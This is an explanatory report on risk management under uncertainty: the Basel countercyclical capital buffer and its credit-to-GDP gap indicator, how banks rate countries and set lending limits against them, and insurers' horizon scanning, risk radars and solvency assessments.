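The stress capital buffer differs from bank to bank, but the countercyclical buffer has one rate for a whole country. The central bank or regulator normally sets it between zero and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and reviews it every quarter. It can announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, to give banks time to raise the capital, and it can cut the rate immediately. A bank that lends in several countries has a buffer rate equal to the average of their rates, weighted by its lending in each. If 70 percent of its lending is in a country with a 2 percent rate and 30 percent in a country with a 0.5 percent rate, its buffer is 1.55 percent. Foreign banks therefore face the same rate as local ones on loans in a given country and can't undercut them.

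According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer is meant to let banks keep lending when a credit boom ends. The regulator raises it during the boom and releases it when losses arrive, so that banks can absorb them. A higher buffer may also slow the boom a little, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit.

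### From debt to a capital requirement

The calculation has three steps. The first divides the total debt of a country's households and non-financial companies by its annual output:

$$\text{ratio}_t = \frac{\text{credit}_t}{\text{GDP}_t} \times 100$$

Credit here includes bonds and loans from foreign lenders and from firms that aren't banks. Banks can suffer from a credit boom that others financed, and a narrower measure would encourage them to move loans off their own books. The Committee left out government debt because it tends to rise in recessions, which would make the signal less clear.

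The second step finds the trend. In most countries debt has grown faster than output for decades as more people gained access to mortgages and other loans, so a high ratio alone proves little. The credit-to-GDP gap is the distance, in percentage points, between the ratio and its long-run trend. Statisticians estimate the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which picks the line $\mu$ that minimises

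$$\sum_{t}(\text{ratio}_t-\mu_t)^2+\lambda\sum_{t}\big[(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)-(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The first sum grows when the line moves away from the data, and the second grows when the line bends. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes bending more and so gives a straighter trend. Economists use 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. The Committee uses 400,000, which amounts to assuming that credit cycles last about four times as long. It also wants a "one-sided" filter, in which the trend for any quarter uses only the data up to that quarter, because regulators don't have later data when they make a decision.

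The third step turns the gap $G$ into a buffer $B$, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

$$B=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G\le 2\\[2pt] 2.5\times\dfrac{G-2}{8} & \text{if } 2<G<10\\[6pt] 2.5 & \text{if } G\ge 10\end{cases}$$

A gap of 6 points lies halfway between the two thresholds, so the buffer is 1.25 percent, half the maximum. For a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $1.25 billion of extra capital.

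The Committee illustrated the method with British figures. The last column below applies the formula to them.

| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, fourth | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
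| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Britain's banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. The gap had passed 2 points three years before the crisis and reached 10 points one year before it. Since banks get up to a year to comply, the full buffer would have come into force just as the crisis started.

The Committee aimed to set the lower threshold low enough that banks would start building capital two or three years before a crisis, but high enough to require no buffer in normal times. It aimed to set the upper threshold low enough that the buffer would have reached its maximum before the worst crises on record, such as the American one of 2007 and Japan's in the 1990s.

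### Why this indicator won

The main evidence comes from Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*. They collected data on 36 countries, in some cases back to 1960, and dated 49 banking crises, 36 of which had enough data to test the gap. They tried a range of thresholds for each candidate indicator, counting a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years and as a false alarm otherwise. They looked for the indicator with the fewest false alarms among those that caught at least two thirds of the crises.

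| Indicator | Threshold | Crises caught | Calm quarters with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 10 points | 67% | 11% |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 2 points | 89% | 38% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 8 points | 69% | 16% |
| Property price growth | 7% | 68% | 20% |
| GDP growth | 4.5% | 68% | 42% |
| Bank profits, as a share of assets | 0.7% | 71% | 57% |

Bank profits were the worst indicator, which fits the idea that banks look healthy before every crisis. GDP growth was only slightly better, because many booms end without a banking crisis.

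Even with false alarms in only 11 percent of calm quarters, a signal at the higher threshold means about an even chance of a crisis within three years. Crises came about once every 20 to 25 years in the sample, so calm quarters far outnumbered dangerous ones. As a rough calculation, suppose a country has 17 calm years for every three that lead up to a crisis. On average, a gap above 10 points would give a false alarm in nearly two of the calm years and a correct warning in at most two of the other three. Drehmann and colleagues reply that some of these false alarms were early warnings, and that others came before serious bank troubles that never became an official crisis.

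The gap also misses some crises. In the year before Germany's banks got into trouble in 2007, the German gap averaged 11 points below zero. German banks had lost money on foreign assets, which a measure of German debt can't capture. Australia, by contrast, had an average gap of 17 points in 2007 and no banking crisis.

A bigger weakness is that the gap is no use for deciding when to release the buffer. In Britain it kept widening for a year and a half after the crisis began, because companies drew on existing credit lines and GDP fell. A fall in GDP raises the credit-to-GDP ratio even without new borrowing. If a country's ratio is 150 percent and annual GDP falls by a tenth, the ratio rises to about 167 percent, and the formula would give the maximum buffer in the middle of a slump. Drehmann and colleagues tested other measures for the release. The best, a fall in credit growth to below 8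 percent, caught only a little over 40 percent of crises at their start. The extra yield on corporate bonds caught three of the four crises for which they had data, but with so many false alarms that it was almost worthless.

### The gap changes after the fact

The most damaging criticism came from two Federal Reserve economists. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, calculated the American gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010 twice, first with only the data up to that quarter and then with the full record. With the Committee's filter, the typical revision was about three quarters as large as the typical gap. The two versions had opposite signs 27 percent of the time, so credit that looked above trend at the time later looked below it, or the reverse. When the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its historical range, the point at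 which they assumed a regulator would act, the final gap was in its own top tenth only 40 percent of the time.

This happens mainly because the filter's trend estimate is unreliable at the end of a series. Corrections to the underlying statistics explain little of it. In the middle of a series, the filter can use data on both sides of a point to tell a lasting rise from a temporary one. At the latest quarter, which is the one a regulator needs, it has only past data.

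Edge and Meisenzahl also estimated the effects of a false signal. Several methods of estimating the trend would have signalled excessive credit at the end of 2001, when the United States was just coming out of a recession, though the full record later showed no such excess. If regulators had imposed a 2 percent buffer then, banks would have been $24 billion short of capital and would have cut lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. The upper figure assumes that banks also rebuilt a cushion of one percentage point above the new requirement. In that case, inflation-adjusted bank lending would have shrunk in 2002 much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990 and 2007. Edge and Meisenzahl expected interest rates on loans to rise only slightly.

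Two of the indicator's designers, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, answered in an article for the BIS (2014). They agreed that the trend gets revised but argued that this doesn't matter for the buffer, because a regulator needs a number that rises before crises, whether or not it measures the "true" excess of credit. They compared the real-time and revised gaps as predictors, and the real-time gap did better except when the crisis was less than a year away. In a separate test of six indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012, the gap was the best single predictor two to five years ahead. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments was better.

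The reply is largely right about prediction, and the American example partly supports it. Credit grew even faster after 2001, which raised later estimates of the earlier trend and made the earlier gap look smaller. The boom that ended in 2008 may therefore have helped make the warning look like a false alarm. An official who acted on it would have been about six years early and would have reduced lending during a weak recovery. The article plays down this drawback, citing studies in which an extra percentage point of capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

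The gap's predictive record also has limits. The 2014 test reuses many of the crises that led to the choice of the gap, so it isn't independent evidence. The gap did less well in emerging economies, where it was barely better than chance more than three years ahead of a crisis, although that sample had no more than ten crises. A long boom also raises the trend, which narrows the gap. The Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 and then faded before the crisis came in 2008. Drehmann and James Yetman later tested several fixes and found that these had problems too, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*.

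### What regulators do with the formula

The Basel Committee meant the formula to guide regulators, not to set the buffer automatically. In an early version of the proposal, quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, it said that a strict rule would require confidence that the indicator would never send false signals, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible". The final guidance calls the formula's result a "common reference point". Regulators must calculate and publish it, but may set a different buffer if they explain why. They should also look at other evidence, such as property prices and surveys of lending conditions, and ignore a gap that has widened only because GDP fell. The Bank of England announced in 2014 that it would watch 18 core indicators, including the gap.

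The buffer's first large test came in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero on March 11, and Sweden soon cut its own from 2.5 percent to zero. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), in a survey of 33 countries for Norway's central bank, called this the first time that regulators had used the buffer widely in a downturn. Officials made these cuts by judgment, because they could see a shock coming that had nothing to do with debt. The formula would have favored a higher buffer, since a collapse in GDP raises the ratio of credit to GDP. The United States had no buffer to release, because the Federal Reserve had kept it at zero since adopting it.

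Many European regulators concluded that they needed a buffer in place before the next surprise, even if credit wasn't booming. They now aim for a "positive neutral" rate, which keeps the buffer above zero when risks look ordinary. Seventeen countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) do this, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. The title refers to the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Regulators that use the approach expect to start building the buffer earlier, but they don't expect it to be higher at the peak of a boom.

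Greece shows how far this moves from the formula. Its central bank kept the rate at 0.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while finding no excessive credit growth, according to the Greek newspaper To Manifesto. Rates elsewhere are much higher:

| Country | Buffer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2.25% | from October 1, 2027 |
| Britain | 2% | kept unchanged in November 2026 |
| Czech Republic | 1.5% | from July 1, 2027, up from 1.25% |
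| Lithuania | 1.25% | from August 1, 2027 |
| Greece | 0.5% | kept unchanged in the second quarter of 2026 |

The Croatian and Lithuanian figures are from the ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026), and the British one is from *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026), a short report by Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. The Bank of England's reason was that the buffer helps banks withstand unexpected shocks, which treats it more as insurance than as a response to the credit cycle. According to Jyotsna V's *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*, the Czech central bank gave the more traditional reasons of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices.

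Some regulators also use the same buffer to cover other risks. Belgium had a separate buffer for mortgage loans, but decided to drop it from July 2026 and cover the remaining risk with the countercyclical buffer, according to the ESRB. One broad buffer is simpler, and the regulator can release all of it at once, but it is harder for a bank to tell which risk the capital is for.

### Rules and judgement

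A rule is most useful when the right decision is unpopular. Few people want banks to hold more capital in a boom, when nothing seems to be wrong, but officials can cite a published formula to justify the requirement. No single bank can influence the indicator, whereas Silicon Valley Bank could get back inside its own limit by changing an assumption about its depositors. The formula keeps these advantages even if it is only a starting point, provided that the regulator has to explain publicly why it departed from it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wanted such explanations to rest on careful analysis, because almost any country can find a past episode in which the gap was wrong.

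But economists could write the formula only because they had dozens of past crises to fit it to, and nobody has such a record for, say, a rule tied to the spread of open-weight models. Even with that record, the formula doesn't show when to release the buffer, so regulators have always relied on judgement to loosen it. The positive neutral rate also reduces the need for prediction when building the buffer up. Banks hold more capital in quiet years, so the regulator has something to release even if no indicator predicts the next shock.

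The formula is then useful only for showing when the ordinary buffer isn't enough, which is less than its designers intended. A regulator that already requires 2 percent has little room to respond before reaching the usual maximum of 2.5 percent. It can go higher, but other countries don't have to apply the part above 2.5 percent to their own banks, so foreign lenders could gain an advantage just as the boom becomes dangerous.

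## How do banks rate countries, and do the ratings warn in time?

The countercyclical buffer rate depends on where a bank lends, but it addresses only the risk from local credit booms. A bank that lends abroad can also lose money if a foreign government defaults, a currency collapses or a war starts. The bank can't influence these events, so it rates each country and uses the rating to cap its lending there.

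The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publishes the main American guidance on country risk, a handbook for bank examiners called *Country Risk Management* (2016). The handbook defines country risk as the danger that a foreign country's economy, society or politics will damage a bank's finances. This includes transfer risk, the risk that a borrower cannot pay because its country lacks or restricts foreign exchange.

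Suppose a Russian company owes an American bank $10 million, has more than enough rubles to cover the debt, and is willing to pay. The bank still might not get its dollars. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its government banned transfers of foreign currency above certain amounts and let companies pay their debts in rubles, according to the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson.

### From a rating to a limit

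The OCC expects a bank to formally analyse, at least once a year, each country where it does business. The analysts look at how much the country owes abroad, how much of that falls due soon, and how many months of imports its central bank could pay for from its reserves. They also judge whether the government is stable and whether the courts treat foreign creditors fairly, then summarise their conclusions in a rating. Normally no private borrower may have a better rating than its government. Bankers call this the sovereign ceiling, and it makes sense because a government that runs out of dollars can stop everyone else in the country from getting them.

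The bank then uses the rating to help set an exposure limit, in dollars or as a percentage of its capital. Senior risk managers or directors approve the limits at least once a year, considering the rating alongside the bank's strategy, its risk appetite and its lending to neighbouring countries. They review a limit sooner if the country gets into trouble, and staff escalate any breach. The OCC also wants banks to stress test their foreign lending and make contingency plans, including for leaving a country altogether.

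Suppose a bank with $12 billion of capital rates countries from 1 (safest) to 10. It will lend up to 10 percent of its capital to a country rated 4, but only 4 percent to a country rated 6. When analysts downgrade a country from 4 to 6, its limit falls from $1.2 billion to $480 million. If the bank already has $900 million of loans there, it is now $420 million over the limit. It can stop renewing short-term credit, but it usually can't call in a five-year loan because a rating has changed, so a downgrade a year before a crisis protects the bank far more than one a week before.

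Actual practice was looser when examiners surveyed banks for the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee's *Common Practices for Country Risk Management in U.S. Banks* (1998), shortly after the Asian financial crisis. Every bank surveyed had country limits, but few had formal limits for a whole region, although the crisis had just spread from one Asian country to the next. When conditions in a country worsened, most banks relied on informal contact between experienced managers. One large bank did not rate France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland or Britain because it considered them about as safe as the United States. In its later handbook, the OCC tells banks to analyse developed countries too, and cites Greece's 2012 debt restructuring.

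### The committee that rates countries in default

American regulators also rate some countries. In 1979 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) set up the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee so that examiners would treat a country's transfer risk the same way at every bank. Each agency appoints three of the committee's nine voting members. The committee meets every October and sends its ratings only to banks that have lent to the countries concerned.

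Its procedures are in the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC's *Guide to the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee Process* (2008). The committee considers countries in default to which American banks have lent at least $1 billion in total, and some smaller cases where the loans are large relative to several banks' capital. It gives them one of three ratings:

- Substandard: the country isn't meeting its foreign debts, and it either has no adequate economic programme or has not agreed a workable rescheduling with its banks.
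- Value impaired: the arrears have lasted. The country meets more than one of four tests, such as six months without full interest payments or more than a year of missing rescheduled terms.
- Loss: the loan is essentially uncollectible, for example because the government has repudiated its debts.

Banks generally must set aside a special reserve for loans rated value-impaired. Congress required this in 1983, after a growing number of foreign loans went bad. Under the OCC's rule, the reserve is normally 10 percent of the loan in the first year and, if the regulators require more, another 15 percent in each later year. On a $100 million loan, the reserve would be $10 million in the first year and, with the increase, $25 million in the second. The bank takes the money out of its income and can't count it as capital, though it may write down the loan by the same amount instead. Loans made after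 the rating are exempt as long as the borrower keeps paying, so the rule doesn't penalize banks for lending that helps a country recover.

Before 2008, the committee also rated countries that were paying their debts. It graded them strong, moderately strong or weak, and sometimes used a fourth category, "other transfer risk problems", for a country that was still paying but seemed about to stop. In November 2008 the agencies abolished all four categories and limited the ratings to countries in default. They argued that banks had become better at analysing foreign governments, that more information was available, and that a narrower process would be less burdensome.

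The change removed the only part of the process that could have warned anyone. In the 1998 survey, large banks had valued the committee's grades for healthy countries as a check on their own. But the committee normally met only once a year, so its warnings would have been slow, and a bank that waited for its grades would have been managing its lending badly. The remaining rule stops banks from reporting a defaulted loan at its full value.

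### How one published score works

Banks also buy ratings from outside firms. One of the best documented is the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG), which began in 1980 and now covers about 140 countries every month. The PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* sets out the whole calculation, which has 22 components. More points mean less risk.

Twelve components are political and add up to 100 points. The firm's editors score them by judgement, using a fixed set of questions. The scores in these tables are for an invented middle-income country.

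| Political component | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Government stability | 12 | 8.0 |
| Socioeconomic conditions | 12 | 5.5 |
| Investment profile | 12 | 8.0 |
| Internal conflict | 12 | 8.5 |
| External conflict | 12 | 9.5 |
| Corruption | 6 | 2.5 |
| Military in politics | 6 | 4.0 |
| Religious tensions | 6 | 5.0 |
| Law and order | 6 | 3.5 |
| Ethnic tensions | 6 | 4.0 |
| Democratic accountability | 6 | 4.0 |
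| Bureaucracy quality | 4 | 2.0 |
| Total | 100 | 64.5 |

The other ten components come from statistics, which the firm converts into points on fixed scales. Five are financial and five economic, and each group is worth 50 points.

| Component | Invented country | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt, share of GDP | 55% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Debt service, share of exports | 18% | 10 | 8.0 |
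| Current account, share of exports | −15% | 15 | 10.5 |
| Reserves, in months of imports | 3.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Exchange rate against the dollar over a year | −8% | 10 | 9.0 |
| Financial total | | 50 | 34.5 |
| GDP per head, share of the average country's | 60% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Real GDP growth | 2.7% | 10 | 8.0 |
| Inflation | 8% | 10 | 7.5 |
| Budget balance, share of GDP | −3.5% | 10 | 6.0 |
| Current account, share of GDP | −4.5% | 15 | 10.0 |
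| Economic total | | 50 | 34.0 |

The composite score is half the sum of the three totals:

$$\text{composite} = 0.5 \times (64.5 + 34.5 + 34.0) = 66.5$$

A score of 80 or more means very low risk, 70 to 79.9 low, 60 to 69.9 moderate, 50 to 59.9 high, and anything less very high. The invented country is a moderate risk.

If a neighbour massed troops on the country's border and the editors cut external conflict from 9.5 to zero, the composite would drop by 4.75 points to 61.75, which is still moderate risk. If the central bank then ran out of reserves, the composite would lose one more point and the rating would still be moderate. Reserves are one of the main things bankers watch for transfer risk, but they can never move the composite by more than 2.5 points. A real war would eventually lower other components too, such as growth and the exchange rate, but mostly after the damage had begun.

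A bank can partly avoid this problem by looking at the components separately or changing their weights, which the PRS Group encourages. Other publishers use different weights. Euromoney, for example, has given 30 percent each to political risk and economic performance and 10 percent to existing credit ratings. Because such a score already includes credit ratings, a bank that uses it as a second opinion on them is partly counting them twice.

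### When a listing triggers extra checks

A bank can usually decide how much weight to give a rating, but it has less choice about the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and it lists countries whose controls on these crimes have serious gaps.

The FATF publishes two lists of countries. Countries under "increased monitoring", informally the grey list, are working with the FATF to fix their problems. For countries on the black list, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) calls on all governments to apply enhanced due diligence and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Under enhanced due diligence, banks monitor customers and transactions connected with the country more closely for anything unusual.

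On October 30, 2026, the task force took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list (Newsroom America, 2026, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*). Vietnam stayed on and received a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Iran and North Korea face countermeasures. Myanmar still faced only the extra checks at the end of October, although Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) had told firms in May that the task force would consider countermeasures if the country made no further progress by June.

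The task force can't bind a bank directly, so a bank's legal duties depend on national law. The US Treasury tells banks to consider the lists when they review their obligations and procedures. In the European Union, the European Commission has a mandate to name high-risk countries itself, and EU law then requires banks to apply enhanced checks to business involving those countries.

This is the clearest case in banking of a fixed response to an outside body's finding. Banks must follow the list even if their own analysts disagree or the business is profitable. But the lists measure the quality of a country's financial crime controls, which is only loosely related to whether its borrowers will pay. Monaco spent time on the grey list although it is rich and uses the euro. Russia blocked dollar payments in 2022 but isn't on the black list. The OCC treats compliance with the task force's standards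 as one of many factors in a country's rating.

### What the record shows

In the best-known test of commercial ratings, *Country risk measures*, Oetzel, Bettis and Zenner (2001) compared eleven widely used measures with currency swings, their stand-in for country risk, in 17 countries over 19 years. They concluded that the measures were very poor predictors of periods of intense instability and asked why managers still relied on them.

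Using currency crises as a stand-in makes the result harder to apply to bank lending. A currency can fall sharply while borrowers keep paying, and a government that fixes its exchange rate can seize foreign factories without moving the currency at all. Still, devaluation is one of the main ways a country's troubles hurt foreign lenders, because a borrower who earns pesos then needs many more of them to repay each dollar. Ratings that miss currency crises therefore miss much of what worries banks. The ratings do have some predictive value, since on average, over many countries and years, worse political ratings have preceded more claims on political risk insurance.

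Russia in 2022 was a harder test of timing because its troops had been visibly gathering for months. When it invaded Ukraine on February 24, the three largest credit rating agencies all still rated it investment grade, the range for borrowers unlikely to default. Standard & Poor's cut it below that level the next day, and Fitch and Moody's each cut it by six grades in the first days of March. AM Best, which rates insurers, moved Russia to the worst of its five country tiers on March 9.

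Financial markets gave no better warning. S&P Global (2022) used market prices to calculate the chance that each of 22 Russia-related companies would default within a year. The median was 2.5 percent on February 21, three days before the invasion, and 23.1 percent on March 8.

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia had little foreign debt, a large trade surplus and roughly $630 billion of reserves, so it would have scored well on most of the financial components in the International Country Risk Guide. Western governments then froze the central bank's assets abroad, which immediately made much of the reserves unusable. MSCI, which rates governments on environmental, social and governance issues, cut two of Russia's scores to zero after the invasion, explaining that some of its historical data no longer measured the risk accurately.

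The PRS Group says it did better. In *From the CEO*, its chief executive, McKee (2022), wrote after the invasion that the firm had warned clients the previous October of a likely attack and had adjusted the relevant scores from November. That may be true, but a claim made afterwards is weak evidence. McKee's letter for January 2022 discussed Russia mainly in terms of bond yields and the ruble, and mentioned a "possible invasion" only in passing. In the same letter, McKee wrote that the firm's scores had foreseen a coup in Burkina Faso, and that scores had changed that month for about 100 of 141 countries. With so many changes, some will come before almost any crisis. Judging the scores as warnings would also require counting the false alarms, as Drehmann and his colleagues did for the credit-to-GDP gap.

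### Ranking countries and timing crises

Defenders of country ratings reply that the ratings are meant to rank countries, not to predict the month of a crisis. The official documents partly support this. The OCC wants ratings that distinguish one country's risks from another's, and the PRS Group stresses that its fixed scales make countries comparable. A ranking can be useful even if every crisis comes as a surprise. If one in ten low-rated countries defaults over some period, compared with one in a hundred high-rated ones, a bank should lend less to the low-rated group.

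On this view, the limit on lending to a country protects the bank, and the country's rating only determines how large that limit is. A bank that had kept its Russian loans to 2 percent of its capital could have lost all of them in March 2022 and survived without predicting the loss. Regulators adopted the positive neutral buffer for much the same reason.

The defence is valid but limited, and it doesn't excuse the Russian ratings. The agencies got the ranking wrong as well as the timing. Before the invasion, they ranked Russia among the safer borrowers, so a bank that followed them would have set a generous limit. Firms also sell ratings partly as forecasts. The PRS Group publishes best-case and worst-case scores for one and five years ahead, and its chief executive advertises the coups it has foreseen.

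In the 1998 survey, some senior credit managers thought that outside ratings of emerging markets were often half a grade to a full grade too high, and their banks assigned lower ratings of their own. That margin might have reduced a bank's lending to Russia, but by far less than a rating six grades lower would have. For a country whose government could start a war or draw severe sanctions, a bank also needs a cap on lending that stays low however good the economic figures look.

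## How do insurers track risks that have no loss history?

Country ratings draw on decades of defaults and devaluations, and insurers usually have past data too. They count how often homes in a district burn down, multiply by the average cost, and charge a premium somewhat above the result. If an insurer has never paid a claim for some hazard, it has nothing to count. It may still have to pay for a future loss, a risk insurers call silent exposure, because many policies cover any loss that their wording doesn't exclude.

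Asbestos is the example that still worries insurers. Workers who handled the mineral often fell ill decades later, and insurers had to pay under liability policies they had sold long before. Swiss Re (2019), a company that insures other insurers, put the losses at $100 billion and rising. In 2000 its chief risk officer asked what the next asbestos would be, and the company built a system to look for it. Other large insurers now run similar searches, which they call horizon scanning. They look for emerging risks, which are new or changing risks that are hard to quantify and may have a large effect.

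### How a signal moves through Swiss Re

Swiss Re's system is called SONAR, short for "systematic observation of notions associated with risk". It starts with an internal website where employees post concerns. According to Swiss Re's *SONAR* page, these employees include client managers, risk experts and underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price. Suppose an underwriter who insures harvests hears that a common fungicide has stopped working in one region. She posts a short note, and colleagues discuss it online. Specialists in emerging risks periodically group related notes and judge what each group could cost the company. They also collect signals from outside researchers and scanning software, then study a few topics in depth, according to Swiss Re's *Emerging risks*.

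Swiss Re publishes some of the results in a report. The 2025 edition, which was still the newest on the company's site in June 2026, has eight themes and gives each one an impact rating and a time frame (Swiss Re, 2025).

| Theme | Time frame | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | Short-term | High |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Short-term | High |
| Fungi | Short-term | Medium |
| New technologies in healthcare | Short-term | Medium |
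| Drones | Short-term | Low |
| Lawsuits over plastics | Medium-term | Medium |
| Shortages of workers and skills | Medium-term | Medium |
| Ultra-processed foods | Medium-term | Low |

Fungi are on the list because they are adapting to warmer temperatures and because farmers have overused fungicides, which breeds resistant strains. Swiss Re's specialists also score each theme from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact) for six parts of the business. They expect fungi to matter most for specialty insurance, which includes crops, and for casualty insurance, which covers liability. A grower might claim for a ruined harvest, and a fungicide maker for the cost of a lawsuit. Floods could lead to more mould in buildings, drug-resistant infections could raise life and health claims, and food shortages could unsettle the markets in which insurers invest.

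Swiss Re gives these lines the same "short-term" label, but it expects property and health claims to rise gradually and thinks the agricultural losses could come at any time. A crop underwriter and a life underwriter should therefore plan differently.

Patrick Raaflaub, Swiss Re's chief risk officer at the time, described two responses to an emerging risk in Insurance Day's *How to define an emerging risk*. Underwriters can protect the company, for example by excluding the hazard, or they can sell cover for it. They can do some of both with fungi. Insurers already sell product recall cover to producers who meet certain risk management standards. Underwriters and their managers still have to decide how to respond to a SONAR rating, because the rating does not itself set a limit.

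Timing makes that decision hard, because excluding a risk too early leaves clients without protection and waiting too long lets losses build up. American home insurers waited to exclude mould. Claims surged in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and in 2001 a Texas jury awarded one family $32.1 million. By 2003 regulators in about 40 states had approved policies that excluded or limited mould cover. The insurers could recover fairly quickly because most home policies renew every year. A liability policy can produce claims decades after it expires, so an early warning is worth far more to liability insurers.

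Swiss Re has published the full history of one earlier signal, the spread of bacteria that resist antibiotics. An employee raised it in a note on a website in 2010, and it appeared in an internal report in 2011 and on the group's map of emerging risks from 2012. By 2018 it had reached a risk update for the whole group, and researchers in the life and health business had added scenarios of partial and complete resistance to the company's influenza model. The signal took about eight years to reach the models and reports that managers use.

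The World Health Organization published a global strategy on antimicrobial resistance in 2001, but Swiss Re dates the WHO's first look at the problem to April 2014 and presents its own work as early detection, which overstates how early it was. Swiss Re also chose this example itself, just as the PRS Group chose to cite coups it had foreseen. According to Swiss Re's *Our SONAR framework*, many signals never turn into emerging risks, but the company gives no figure.

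### Reading a risk radar

Many insurers summarise their scanning in a risk radar, a chart that shows each risk as a dot on a radar screen. A widely shared one comes from the CRO Forum, a group of insurers' chief risk officers. Its Emerging Risks Initiative has existed since 2005, according to AXA (2021), a French insurer and member.

The Emerging Risks Initiative's *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2019) plots risks as dots in two bands. According to its legend, one band holds risks whose first significant impact the group expects within one to five years, and the other holds those it expects in five to ten. The size of a dot shows whether the expected impact is small, medium or high. The angle has no scale, and designers of such charts mostly use it to group related risks or to spread the dots out.

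If a risk appears as a large dot in the nearer band, the insurer needs to make a decision soon, perhaps on policy wording. A large dot in the further band may only justify some research. The chart doesn't show probability, so a disaster with a one in five chance would look the same as one with a one in a thousand chance.

The positions of the dots also rest on judgement, because the working group's members rate impact and timing from their own expert opinion, according to Allianz Commercial's *Emerging Risks Initiative*. In 2022 they added climate engineering and the risks of objects in low Earth orbit, and removed food and water supply. Allianz Commercial reports that the CRO Forum published a full report on space risks in November 2025, three years after the dot appeared. Few insurers would have lost much by waiting, but three years would be a long time for a risk that developed as fast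 as a virus spreads.

### From scanning to risk appetite

Charting a risk doesn't by itself change how much capital an insurer holds, but insurance law connects risks to capital through the own risk and solvency assessment, in which an insurer works out for itself how much capital its risks call for. In the European Union, insurers must carry out this assessment under Solvency II, the law that has governed their capital since 2016.

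The ordinary capital requirement under Solvency II is meant to cover an insurer's losses in all but the worst year in 200. Nobody can calculate the losses from a one-in-200-year outbreak of resistant fungi, and the standard formula has no entry for one. The insurer must also do its own assessment, which looks beyond the formula to its particular risks, its business plan and the risk limits its directors have approved. It repeats the assessment regularly, and without delay if its risks change significantly, and reports the results to its supervisor.

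The American version comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. It generally applies to insurers with at least $500 million of annual premiums and to groups with at least $1 billion. The NAIC's guidance manual divides the yearly summary into three sections, in which the insurer describes how it identifies and limits its risks, estimates its exposures in normal and stressed conditions, and explains whether the group has enough capital for its plans.

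Suppose a European insurer has €1,000 million of capital and a legal requirement of €600 million, so its risk capacity is €400 million. Its directors want to keep capital at 140 percent of the requirement, or €840 million, so their risk appetite is €160 million. After reading about fungi, staff write a scenario in which a resistant strain ruins harvests in several countries. They estimate €110 million of crop claims and expect food shortages to lower share prices, costing the insurer another €70 million on its investments. The €180 million total would leave €820 million of capital, or 137 percent of the requirement, which is well above the legal minimum but below the directors' floor. Limiting crop losses in this scenario to €90 million would bring the insurer back to 140 percent.

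In its annual report for 2025, Swiss Re says that most of the uncertainty comes from known risks that interact or accumulate, and much less from isolated events. The company describes its search for emerging risks as part of its ordinary risk identification, alongside the limits that its executives set and monitor.

The assessment's weakness is that the insurer chooses the scenario. If the staff had assumed that the strain stayed in one country, the problem would have disappeared from the calculation, much as Silicon Valley Bank's breach did. The result also doesn't automatically raise the legal requirement. A supervisor can question the assumptions, but only if it knows enough about crop fungi.

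### Limits that need no probability

Lloyd's of London is a market in which syndicates, groups of investors who each back a team of underwriters, sell insurance separately. If most of them cover buildings in Florida, one hurricane could hurt the whole market, so Lloyd's chooses some of the disasters they consider and gives the same ones to every syndicate.

Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes three sets of scenarios. Every syndicate estimates its losses from 11 compulsory events, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, a British flood, terrorism and a cyber event. Each syndicate also defines two events that could cause it material losses and that the other scenarios don't cover. Syndicates have to report specialist events, such as an aviation collision or the loss of satellites, only if the estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

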